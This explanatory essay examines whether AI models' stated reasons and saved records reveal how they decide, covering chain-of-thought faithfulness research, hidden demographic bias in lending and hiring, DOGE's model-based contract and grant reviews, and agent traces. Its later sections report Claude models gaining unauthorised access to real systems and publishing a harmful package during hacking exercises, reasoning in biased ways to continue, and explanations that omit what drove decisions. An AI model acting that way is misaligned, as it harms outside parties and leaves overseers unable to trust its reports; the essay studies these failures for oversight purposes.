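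In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion.

A single pair could be a fluke, but across 2,500 applications, the model's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. A loan officer who read only one explanation from a pair would have seen ordinary lending judgment. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *Position* about models that flatter their users. Each response may look coherent, and the problem becomes clear only when someone compares responses to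 related requests.

The same study also found that the models cited many of the factors that the software proposed, such as how far away an applicant lived or whether they had international experience. For QwQ-32B on loans, the filter for cited factors removed about 97% of the candidate factors. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics unusually often. It brought up one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and the search found no unverbalized biases in its admissions decisions. This is partly because mentioning a factor counts as citing it, even if the reasoning calls it irrelevant and it still affects the decision. On loans, for example, Grok's reasoning described demographic facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

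The method seems to work well on biases that people plant deliberately. When the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide it, the software detected 85% of these secret biases and never flagged an openly stated bias as hidden. The individual results on ordinary models are less certain. For a third of the reported biases, the 95% confidence interval included zero, and some of the edits may have changed more than the intended fact. But every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minority applicants, which would be unlikely if they were all noise. The models are also old now, and nobody has published the same test on their successors.

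### When a model needs to write things down

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the hint experiments. A model can use the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" without working anything out, so there is little reason for the professor to appear in its written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests models with hints that are hard to use.

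The researchers gave three models maths problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer. A model that got the answer right must have used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer. Others hid it, for example in emails suggesting that the reader solve a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and add 4. The researchers collected 21,272 attempts in which the model couldn't have understood the clue without writing out its reasoning. Only three of these attempts plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

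That result is impressive, but the test uses a looser standard than the earlier ones. A model passes if its reasoning multiplies the right numbers, even if it gives a false account of where they came from. When METR required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models often failed even on hard clues. The looser standard is reasonable if the aim is to catch a model doing something it shouldn't. METR had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue, and it identified 99.3% of the attempts that had used a clue while wrongly flagging about 4% of those that hadn't. It did almost as well on easy clues that the reasoning never acknowledged.

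Emmons and colleagues had also argued in 2025 that models need their reasoning text for sufficiently complex tasks, which makes the text worth monitoring. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this but point out that text can be necessary for a decision without containing everything that went into it. That seems right. A reader can find the missing step when a model suddenly produces the answer to a problem it can't solve, but there is no missing step to find when it prefers one adequate job candidate to another, because a sensible person could have chosen either.

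The forum post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers an explanation of how a hint can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned. A model writes things down when doing so helps, for instance to hold an intermediate result, recall a fact or reconsider a mistake. Mentioning the hint usually helps with none of these. But each time the model chooses what to write next, the hint can make a sentence that supports the hinted answer a little more likely, perhaps raising its chance from 5% to 10%. These nudges add up over a page of reasoning.

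Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this by moving reasoning from one prompt to another. They found 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion swayed a model. For each, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the same question without the suggestion, pasted in the opening sentences of that reasoning, and had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they pasted in, the more often the model ended up at the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, not the result of any single sentence. The suggestion also made the model 30% less likely to write "Wait", which it typically writes when it starts to correct itself.

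Macar and colleagues also had a small model judge the same résumés under different names. According to the forum post, a candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender affected how often the model wrote that the candidate was too senior for a mid-level job, and whether it added that seniority could be useful. These remarks affected the decision. "Too senior" could therefore be an accurate report of what counted against a candidate, even though the model might not have written it if the résumé had carried another name.

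Reading more carefully doesn't solve this problem. In the post's informal tests, other models were asked to find the flaw in reasoning that a hint had biased. Even models that could easily answer the original question often agreed with the faulty argument. These results fit the loan example, where neither explanation contained an obvious error.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) found in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* that, on maths and multi-step questions, less faithful reasoning was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but not consistently with whether the answer was right. If the same is true of hiring, explanations may be least reliable for applicants near the cutoff, whose results a small nudge is most likely to change.

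### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling every omission unfaithful, because any explanation in ordinary language has to compress an enormous calculation and will leave things out. To test whether models would mention a hint if given more attempts, they generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention it. For one small model and the professor hint, this chance approached 90% with 16 responses. For hints hidden in the formatting, extra responses barely raised it.

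The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each response has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A model could therefore do this well and still omit the hint about seven times in eight. Researchers can fairly distinguish an incomplete explanation from an unfaithful one, but the compliance officer probably has one stored explanation, and an omission misleads the officer either way.

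Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, suggest a more practical test. A good explanation of one decision should help somebody predict the model's decisions in similar cases. They had 18 models make and explain decisions about matters such as heart disease, income and which employees would leave. Five other models then predicted each decision on a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. If *a*₀ is their accuracy without it and *a*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

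(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. An explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 86% would score 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations did contain real information about how they decided.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

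Most misleading explanations were of a different kind. In predicting income, for example, the predictors went wrong more often when the new case changed someone's education or occupation, but not when it changed their race or sex. This is consistent with the loan results, because a bias that shifts 4% of decisions can be missing from every explanation and hardly affect how well those explanations predict the other decisions. An employer can learn something from the stated reasons about how its system weighs experience, but those reasons are poor evidence that race played no part.

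### Compared with a manager's reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments showed a similar pattern in people. The students who disliked the cold teacher came to find his accent irritating, much as the lending model described the same debt ratio differently depending on the applicant's religion. In both cases the stated reason was a real feature of the person or the file, but something unstated had changed how the students or the model assessed it.

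Like people, a model may be able to report that something was present without being able to report how it affected the answer. When Mehta asked the models after each question whether they had seen a hint, they confirmed it 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that they had deliberately left the hint out of their stated reasons. But the hint was still in the conversation, and by asking about it, Mehta told them what to look for. Nisbett and Wilson's students could also recite the word pairs that had led them to name Tide, yet they sincerely gave other reasons for naming it.

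Models may do better than people in one respect. The people who read the altered novel passage knew no more about its effect on them than people who were guessing. Mayne and colleagues similarly compared each model's explanations with those written by other models that had made the same decision. The model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that they draw on some information an outsider doesn't have. The tasks are too different to conclude that models explain themselves better than people do, but the result is a reason to keep the text.

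The officer can also ask a model for its reasons many times without it remembering its earlier answers, as a manager would. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that identical requests can produce different explanations, so a single explanation proves little. If 50 runs of the administrator's file give 15 different main reasons, the reason in her rejection letter was partly due to chance. Even if all 50 runs give the same reason, her name may have made that reason more likely.

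### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look in a model's internal activations for influences that its text can leave out. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, a technique that takes the activations partway through the model and works out which words they would favour if the calculation stopped there. They looked for words from the hint, such as "Stanford" and "professor", among the top five candidates at points where the written reasoning never mentioned either. Finding one shows that the hint is still present in the calculation while the model writes about something else.

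A model that reads a résumé will represent the name on it somewhere in its activations, whether or not the name affects the decision. To show that the name does affect it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes too. When Karvonen and Marks edited out the direction for race, the gap in interview rates nearly disappeared. This is some of the best evidence that race influenced the decisions even though the model's stated reasons didn't mention it.

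Other researchers train a probe, a simple formula that predicts something about the model from its activations. Young cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, whose probes indicated that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. If a model did this when rejecting an applicant, an overseer would want to know, because the later paragraphs would be justifying a decision the model had already reached. An early decision isn't necessarily biased, though, since a recruiter can also see at a glance that an applicant lacks a required licence.

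These methods are still mostly for researchers. Attempts to put a model's computation directly into words, such as *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), are very recent. Davies and Bearman recommended a set of faithfulness tests for developers to report, but their examples all used only the text and the answers, by planting cues, altering the reasoning or rewording it. They also had to ask developers to give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning text, which is a much smaller request than access to the activations.

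If the company runs a downloadable model, the compliance officer could edit out the direction for race and rerun the office administrator's application. If the rejection then becomes an interview, while repeated runs without the edit still reject her, that would be good evidence that race affected her case, whatever the stated reasons were. The officer would also need to check that the edit hadn't disturbed something else. If the company rents its model, the officer can't make this edit and has to go back to changing the name on the application.

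## What prompts and saved outputs prove when a language model sorts cases

An employer that rents its model can't see inside it, but it can save what went in and what came out. For the office administrator's rejection, a full record would contain:

- the instructions, including any standing text that the company's software adds to every request
- her application in the form the model received it, which may be shorter than what she sent
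- the exact version of the model
- the settings, such as how much randomness the software allows
- the output, with any reasoning text and, if the provider supplies them, the probabilities of the other possible answers

The company should also note who acted on the answer and whether they changed it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when people can overrule an algorithm, a well-kept record shows exactly where they did.

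With a scoring rule, the rule and her file would be enough to recalculate the decision.

### The instructions are not the rule

If a company programs a computer to give two points for each year of experience, the instruction is the whole rule. An instruction to a language model to pick "candidates with strong communication skills" leaves most of the rule out, so the model determines which facts in a résumé show good communication and how much each one matters. Two models could follow the same instruction and choose different people. A compliance officer who reads the instruction learns what the company asked for, which is about as much as they would learn from a memo to a hiring manager.

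Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depended on much more than a stored instruction, and a rented language model satisfies only some of their conditions.

| What the investigator wants | Learned model the employer built | Rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome somebody chose | The column the trainer predicts | Only what the instructions mention |
| The training data | The employer's own past cases | Held by the vendor, and mostly unrelated to the employer |
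| Retraining with a better outcome | Possible | Not possible in practice |
| The same case with one fact changed | Possible | Possible while the model is available |
| The same answer every time | Yes | Not guaranteed |

The missing outcome matters most when the officer wants to explain a gap between groups. An auditor could split the earlier 20-point gap into parts because the employer had made the choices behind it. The vendor of a language model trained it to continue text and then to give answers that people liked. Nobody chose an outcome for office administrators, so even an auditor with all the vendor's data would have no outcome column to replace.

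An auditor can still measure how much the employer's choices added to a racial gap in acceptances. Suppose a system accepts white applicants 9 percentage points more often than Black applicants. The auditor reruns every file without the company's statement about its culture, and the gap falls to 5 points. The auditor then supplies whole résumés instead of first pages, and it falls to 3. With the changes made in that order, the statement accounts for 4 points and the shortened files for 2. Karvonen and Marks ran the reverse test by adding company details to a prompt.

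The last 3 points combine real differences between the applicants with whatever the model learned in training. Changing only the names would show how much of the gap depends on the names, but not where the model learned the preference or whether anyone at the vendor could have prevented it.

### Running the same request again

A language model assigns a score to each possible next word, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, then

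Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*)),

where *T* is the "temperature", the setting that controls randomness. Suppose "yes" leads by 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "yes" 60% of the time, and two runs of the same file agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). At a temperature of 0.2, it answers "yes" 88% of the time. A log with one "no" in it doesn't reveal that the applicant would more often have received a "yes".

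At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the word with the highest score. This removes the deliberate randomness, but answers can still vary because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. A provider's machines may add numbers in a different order depending on the hardware or on how many other customers' requests they are handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied words scores higher. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, one changed word near the start can make the rest of the text quite different.

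The provider may also replace the model behind a product name. Providers often offer dated versions that stay the same, but they eventually retire these versions, and then a customer can't rerun an old decision even if it kept complete records. An employer that uses a downloadable model can avoid this by keeping a copy of the model and the software that runs it.

An employer that rents a model should therefore save the complete request, the dated version and all the settings, and rerun the case while that version is still available. If the model rejects the administrator in 12 of 20 reruns, her rejection was not much more predictable than a coin toss. If it rejects her in all 20, it probably rejects her file at least 86% of the time, because at any lower rate 20 rejections in a row would have less than a 5% chance (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

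Rerunning a scoring rule recreates the decision, while rerunning a language model only shows how often it gives each answer. Those frequencies are enough to find a bias across thousands of applicants, because the random variation averages out, but they may not explain the decision on a single applicant.

### Contracts marked "munchable"

In March 2025 the software engineer Sahil Lavingia joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House body set up to cut federal spending. He worked on contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. On his second day, Lavingia finished the first version of a program that used an older OpenAI model to label contracts "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them, and it gave more than 2,000 contracts that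 label.

The VA hadn't disclosed AI's role, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of marked contracts from a source and reported on them in June 2025.

Some of the firmest evidence came from the ordinary code around the model. The program passed on only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Text beyond that point in a contract can't have affected the answer, whatever the model wrote about it, and an investigator can establish this without running the model.

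Reporters found other problems when they compared the outputs with the contracts. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica's analysis of the prompts also describes a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model had entered "not found" in every field for this contract, but still marked it "munchable" on the grounds that it had no evidence of direct clinical support. Without the saved output, nobody could have told that the model was guessing.

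The prompts were a poor guide to which instructions most affected the model's decisions. Lavingia told the model to mark contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but it marked very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information rarely appears in a contract's first few pages. Nearly all the justifications instead used some version of the phrase "direct patient care", which led the model to mark internet service for VA offices as munchable.

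The prompts were better evidence of what people at DOGE wanted. Lavingia had added clarifications to one part after earlier mistakes, and every one about a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to mark. He thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. An agency that saves only its final prompt would lose most of that history.

The records don't show how much the program affected the cancellations. Lavingia said no contract was cancelled without human review, and the VA said its staff reviewed each decision several times. VA employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. By then the VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the program's list.

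That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. If the program had examined all 76,000 contracts under review and the VA had ignored its list completely, about 600 × 2,000 / 76,000 ≈ 16 cancelled contracts would have been on the list by chance. The true overlap may be much larger than two dozen, because the VA hadn't given Congress details of what it had cancelled. The public had a good record of the model's answers but almost none of how people used them. ProPublica reported that two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

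### Grants marked "DEI"

A lawsuit produced a fuller record of a similar exercise at the National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal agency that funds work in subjects like history and literature. In April 2025 DOGE ended more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, a writers' guild and several grant holders sued. Judge McMahon ruled for them in May 2026 in the *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

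The agency's staff had already rated its recent grants for links to DEI and related subjects and marked 1,162 as not applicable. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by one side in the case, a DOGE employee named Justin Fox then put the short description of each of these grants into ChatGPT. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no followed by a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI. He combined the answers with the staff's ratings in a spreadsheet that listed 1,057 grants as DEI, and copied ChatGPT's explanations into it word for word.

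Few people could have predicted ChatGPT's answers from the question. It classed a whaling museum's new pavilion as DEI because the museum wanted the experience to be "inclusive". It gave the same label to the preservation of Boston Pops concert recordings and to a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes.

Before he met the agency's leaders, Fox had also used a much simpler method, searching grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". The list had no matching terms like "white" or "heterosexual". Anyone who reads this scoring rule can see which groups it singles out. His question to ChatGPT didn't mention any group. Race, religion and sex appeared only in the answers, such as one that classed a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, as DEI because the event had affected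 Black civil rights. If Fox hadn't saved the answers, readers could have learned very little from the question.

McMahon also compared two projects about veterans. ChatGPT's answer was yes for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences and no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss books about war. She concluded that the difference was race. The comparison is suggestive, but it is not a counterfactual test because the two descriptions also differed in other ways. A proper test would replace "Chinese American" with "West Texas" in the first description and submit it many times to the same version of ChatGPT.

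A similar test could check another of McMahon's suspicions, that ChatGPT inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. Fox had asked for the yes or no first, so each explanation came too late to influence the answer, unless his version of ChatGPT reasoned before answering.

### Whose reasons were they?

The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.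 A federal appeals court is now considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

Her reasoning largely avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. ChatGPT's sentence about the Colfax documentary may not describe what caused its yes answer, but the court needed to know why officials had ended the grant. Fox had put that sentence in the spreadsheet and defended it under oath, saying that the film focused on "a specific race". The saved output was strong evidence because he had adopted it. If he had testified that he never read the explanations, they would have shown much less about his motives, though he would still have had to explain why he relied on the answers.

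ChatGPT's answers don't explain all of the cancellations, because many projects lost their grants even though ChatGPT had answered "no" when asked if they were DEI. DOGE also reviewed about 400 grants from the Biden administration that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had marked as DEI, and the plaintiffs say DOGE presumed that these were wasteful. Only about 40 of that administration's grants survived.

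The people affected could not have learned any of this from their letters. One version cited an executive order and the agency's changed priorities. The letters carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who testified that he hadn't known about ChatGPT. When he saw some of ChatGPT's explanations in his deposition, he agreed that they didn't justify ending the grants.

The government at first gave the court 27 documents as the complete basis for the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After the court ordered another search, the government produced about 3,700 more. Some of the officials' messages to each other could not be recovered because they had used Signal, a messaging app, with automatic deletion, but ChatGPT's answers had survived in Fox's spreadsheets. McMahon declined to impose a penalty for the deletions, partly because the plaintiffs had won without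 the messages.

### Asking for a result without stating a rule

The form of an instruction can affect what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it and instructed it by writing a rule for what to report after each roll, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

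About 95% of the people who reported their own die rolls were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote a rule and 12% to 16% of those who set a goal. To cheat with a rule, a participant had to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6," whereas those who set a goal could move the setting towards profit and let the machine misreport the rolls.

An instruction in ordinary language can work like a rule or like a goal. An employer could tell a model to reject everyone over 55, which would leave much the same evidence as the age limits the EEOC alleged at iTutorGroup. The employer could instead ask for people who would "fit in with a young, energetic team", and the model may mark down older applicants although nobody told it to. The experiment suggests that more employers would be willing to write the second instruction. The compliance officer would recognise the first as discrimination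 much more easily.

The experiment is less directly about prompts than this suggests. The participants who cheated most were adjusting a scale and playing for small sums. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language in a later part of the research, they didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. There is also no sign that Fox left DEI undefined to hide anything, since he had typed out a list of groups himself and openly defended his reading of the term.

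The larger difference was that language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Added safeguards reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it, though newer models may refuse more often. A manager whose boss tells him to turn away older applicants might object, and might later testify about the order. If a model complies, the stored prompt may be the only evidence of the order.

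Almost any rejection would be consistent with a prompt that only lists "good communicator" as a criterion, so an overseer could require the company to define its terms before the model reads any files. If the company defines "good communication" as a clear cover letter without spelling mistakes, the compliance officer can read the office administrator's letter and check whether the model applied that standard.

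## Following a decision an agent makes over many steps

Agreeing on the criteria in advance helps only with the files the model reads. An agent that searches for candidates itself also chooses whose files to open, and may make dozens of other choices before anyone gets an interview. Engineers call the stored record of such a run a trace.

Suppose the company now uses a recruiting agent to find an operations manager. The agent searches a database of professional profiles, summarises the ones it finds and ranks the summaries. A complete trace would contain:

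- the instructions, including anything staff told the agent along the way
- the reasoning text the agent wrote between steps
- the tool calls, such as the exact search terms and filters it sent to the database
- the results that came back, which show what the agent had to go on at that point
- any messages to other agents, for instance if one agent searches and another ranks

The tool calls are the best evidence of what the agent did, because they are exactly what the database executed. The reasoning text may give a reason for each step, but it can leave out what influenced the model, as it did in the experiments with planted hints. If a second agent did the ranking, the message it received matters more than the original profiles, which it may never have seen.

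A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the software may periodically replace the older part of the run with a summary. The agent then works from the summary, so the compliance officer also needs both the summary and the text it replaced to see what was lost.

Few human recruiters would have kept even the search terms.

### A fair ranking of a lopsided list

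In this invented example, the database holds 500 men and 500 women who could do the job. The agent searches for people with the title "operations manager" and ten years of unbroken full-time work. Many of the women did the same work under the title "office manager" or took time off to raise children, so the search misses them. The agent then shortlists a fifth of the people it found.

| | Men | Women |
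|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the database | 500 | 500 |
| Found by the search | 200 | 50 |
| Shortlisted | 40 | 10 |

The officer tests the ranking by swapping the names on all 250 summaries, and not one decision changes. The agent also shortlisted 20% of the men it ranked and 20% of the women. Both results are correct, and both concern only the last step. A qualified person's chance of making the shortlist is

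Pr(shortlisted) = Pr(found) × Pr(shortlisted | found),

which is 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% for men and 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% for women. The whole fourfold difference comes from the search. By testing only the people the search had found, the officer made the same mistake as the analyst who adjusted for the diploma.

The summaries can also hide a bias. If the agent wrote that a man "ran the office" and that a woman with the same history "supported the office", swapping the names on the summaries wouldn't change those verbs. To test for this bias, the officer has to change the name in the original profile and have the agent summarize it again.

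The trace helps here because it includes the search terms. A search query is a small scoring rule, and anyone can read it and ask what ten unbroken years of work have to do with the job. An agent may therefore produce readable rules as it works even if nobody can read the model it is built on, unlike a language model that gives a single yes or no. The officer can also rerun the search without the requirement for unbroken work and count the people who appear.

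But the trace doesn't show the 450 missing women. Somebody can notice that they are missing only by comparing the results with the full database, which requires access to the database as it was on the day of the search and some record of people's sex. If the agent searched another company's website, the officer may have neither.

### Changing one fact changes the path

To test the whole process, the officer could change the name on one woman's profile and rerun the agent from the start. If the agent were answering a single yes-or-no request, the officer would have only one answer to compare with the original. But over many steps, the new name might lead the agent to write a slightly warmer summary, decide it has enough good candidates, and stop searching before it finds the last six people it found in the original run. It would then rank her against a different group, and the two runs would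 differ in much more than her name.

The two runs would probably have differed anyway. If the agent has a 95% chance at each step of doing what it did last time, the chance that it repeats a 40-step run exactly is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Different paths can lead to the same shortlist, so the decisions should vary less than the paths do. The outside world also changes between runs. People update their profiles, and if the agent emailed someone during the first run, it may find a reply during the second.

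All this makes the test more expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *g* at the usual 5% threshold, the officer needs roughly

*n* ≈ 7.8 × *d* / *g*²

pairs, where *d* is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers. In the earlier invented test of a language model, 14% of answers changed. Finding a gap of 4 percentage points would then take about 680 pairs. If an agent's runs vary so much that half of all pairs differ, it would take about 2,440. Each pair also requires two complete runs, and if a run involves 100 requests to the model, the total rises from about 1,360 requests to 488,000.

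Keeping the trace up to a chosen point, changing one thing there, and letting the agent continue takes less computation than rerunning the whole task. Replaying this agent from the ranking step would reveal no problem. But if it were replayed from the point where it chose its search terms, with a sentence added about welcoming people who have taken career breaks, it might find three times as many women. Replays can locate a problem, but each covers only what happens after the chosen point, so testing whether a woman's name affected her chances overall still requires complete runs.

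### Reconstructing a failure from its traces

The most detailed public investigation of this kind concerns cybersecurity rather than hiring. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models taking part in hacking exercises had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic reported three such incidents on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September it published a much longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened unnoticed in January.

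The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of work. Because the traces survived, investigators could number the actions and identify where each phase began. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It reached the real internet at action 30 and settled on a plan to publish a harmful software package within about 40 more actions. It published the package at around action 1,400, and fifteen outside machines installed it. Even with records this good, Anthropic got some facts wrong at first. It wrote that a different model had entered several neighbouring systems, then corrected the number to one.

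Working out why the models had acted as they did was much harder. In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that judgment and said it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they had written. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

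Part of the evidence for bias came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly done so for only 1%. This comparison is a little unfair, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model's reasoning mostly didn't address. A second model allows a fairer comparison, because it had spent a long stretch of its run trying to work out whether the internet was real. It took 31% of the evidence from that stretch as a sign that the internet was real, compared with 66% for copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece.

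The investigators also paused the traces at various points and asked Mythos 5 what it was doing. Soon after committing to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that it might be affecting real systems. The figure was close to zero by the time it published the package, then rose to about 40% after the software replaced part of the run with a summary. The answers also depended on how the investigators asked, with acknowledgements rising from 13% to 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

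Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation to use a real company's system. When the investigators asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had. The model may have known this when it acted, but a pointed question can also prompt a model to give a better answer than the one it had acted on.

Edited replays avoid this problem because they measure what the model does. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and its reasoning described the company as real. The investigators added different pieces of information to the trace and counted how often the model kept using the company's system, even if only to read its pages.

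| Added to the trace | Replays in which the model continued |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice that the system doesn't permit access | 23% |
| A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but signs that the model lacked permission made a large difference. A reader could hardly have learned this from the trace, because the model had almost never mentioned permission.

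The replays of Mythos 5 were less reassuring. Just before the model committed to its plan, the investigators added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. If it had gone ahead because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced that share. Only a blunt statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, and in 22% of those the model looked for a simulated substitute.

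The compliance officer could test a stated reason the same way. If the recruiting agent writes that it passed over a woman because of a two-year employment gap, the officer can fill the gap and replay the step. If the agent still passes over her, the gap probably wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one.

Anthropic's last kind of evidence came from inside the models. One tool describes a model's activations in ordinary English. At 44 of 234 points (19%) where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description suggested that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent things.

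It says that in practice it trusts the reasoning text and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd, since relying on the reasoning text caused the mistake in July. The replays seem more persuasive, but they also have faults. Another Claude model had to make up the outside systems' responses, a language model judged many of the results, and the model had often already behaved badly in the trace from which a replay started. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although it published the Mythos 5 trace and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

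### One run is one sample

The replays also changed the interpretation of the one run that seemed to end well. The model that had wondered whether the internet was real eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. When the investigators replayed up to ten actions from the same point, it stopped in only 5.5% of attempts, so someone who read only the original trace would have put too much trust in the model's sense of its limits.

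The agent might still have stopped eventually. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 200 actions about two times in three (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic couldn't tell which was the case. Similarly, a company that finds a balanced shortlist in one recruiting run can't tell whether the next nineteen runs will look the same.

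Repeated runs aren't always independent samples. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs, and it found user accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects were left by other AI instances.

The investigators also added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An employer that tells a recruiting agent to consider all candidates fairly usually does so once, at the start, and the agent may then work for hundreds of steps. Nobody seems to have tested whether such an instruction loses its effect in the same way, and a model in the middle of a hacking exercise may be unusually hard to divert. The officer could check by replaying a late step with the instruction repeated just before it.

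A trace doesn't show where a tendency came from. Anthropic searched the models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. But it had also trained another version of Mythos 5 from the same halfway point as the released model, with more exercises in behaving properly, such as accepting that a task was impossible. That version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This comparison is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues wanted investigators to be able to do with a trainer.

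### Experts expect traces to become less informative

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Most of what Anthropic learned depended on models that wrote out their thoughts at length. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier study, found that reading a model's reasoning caught misbehaviour better than watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had already warned in 2025 that this advantage might be fragile.

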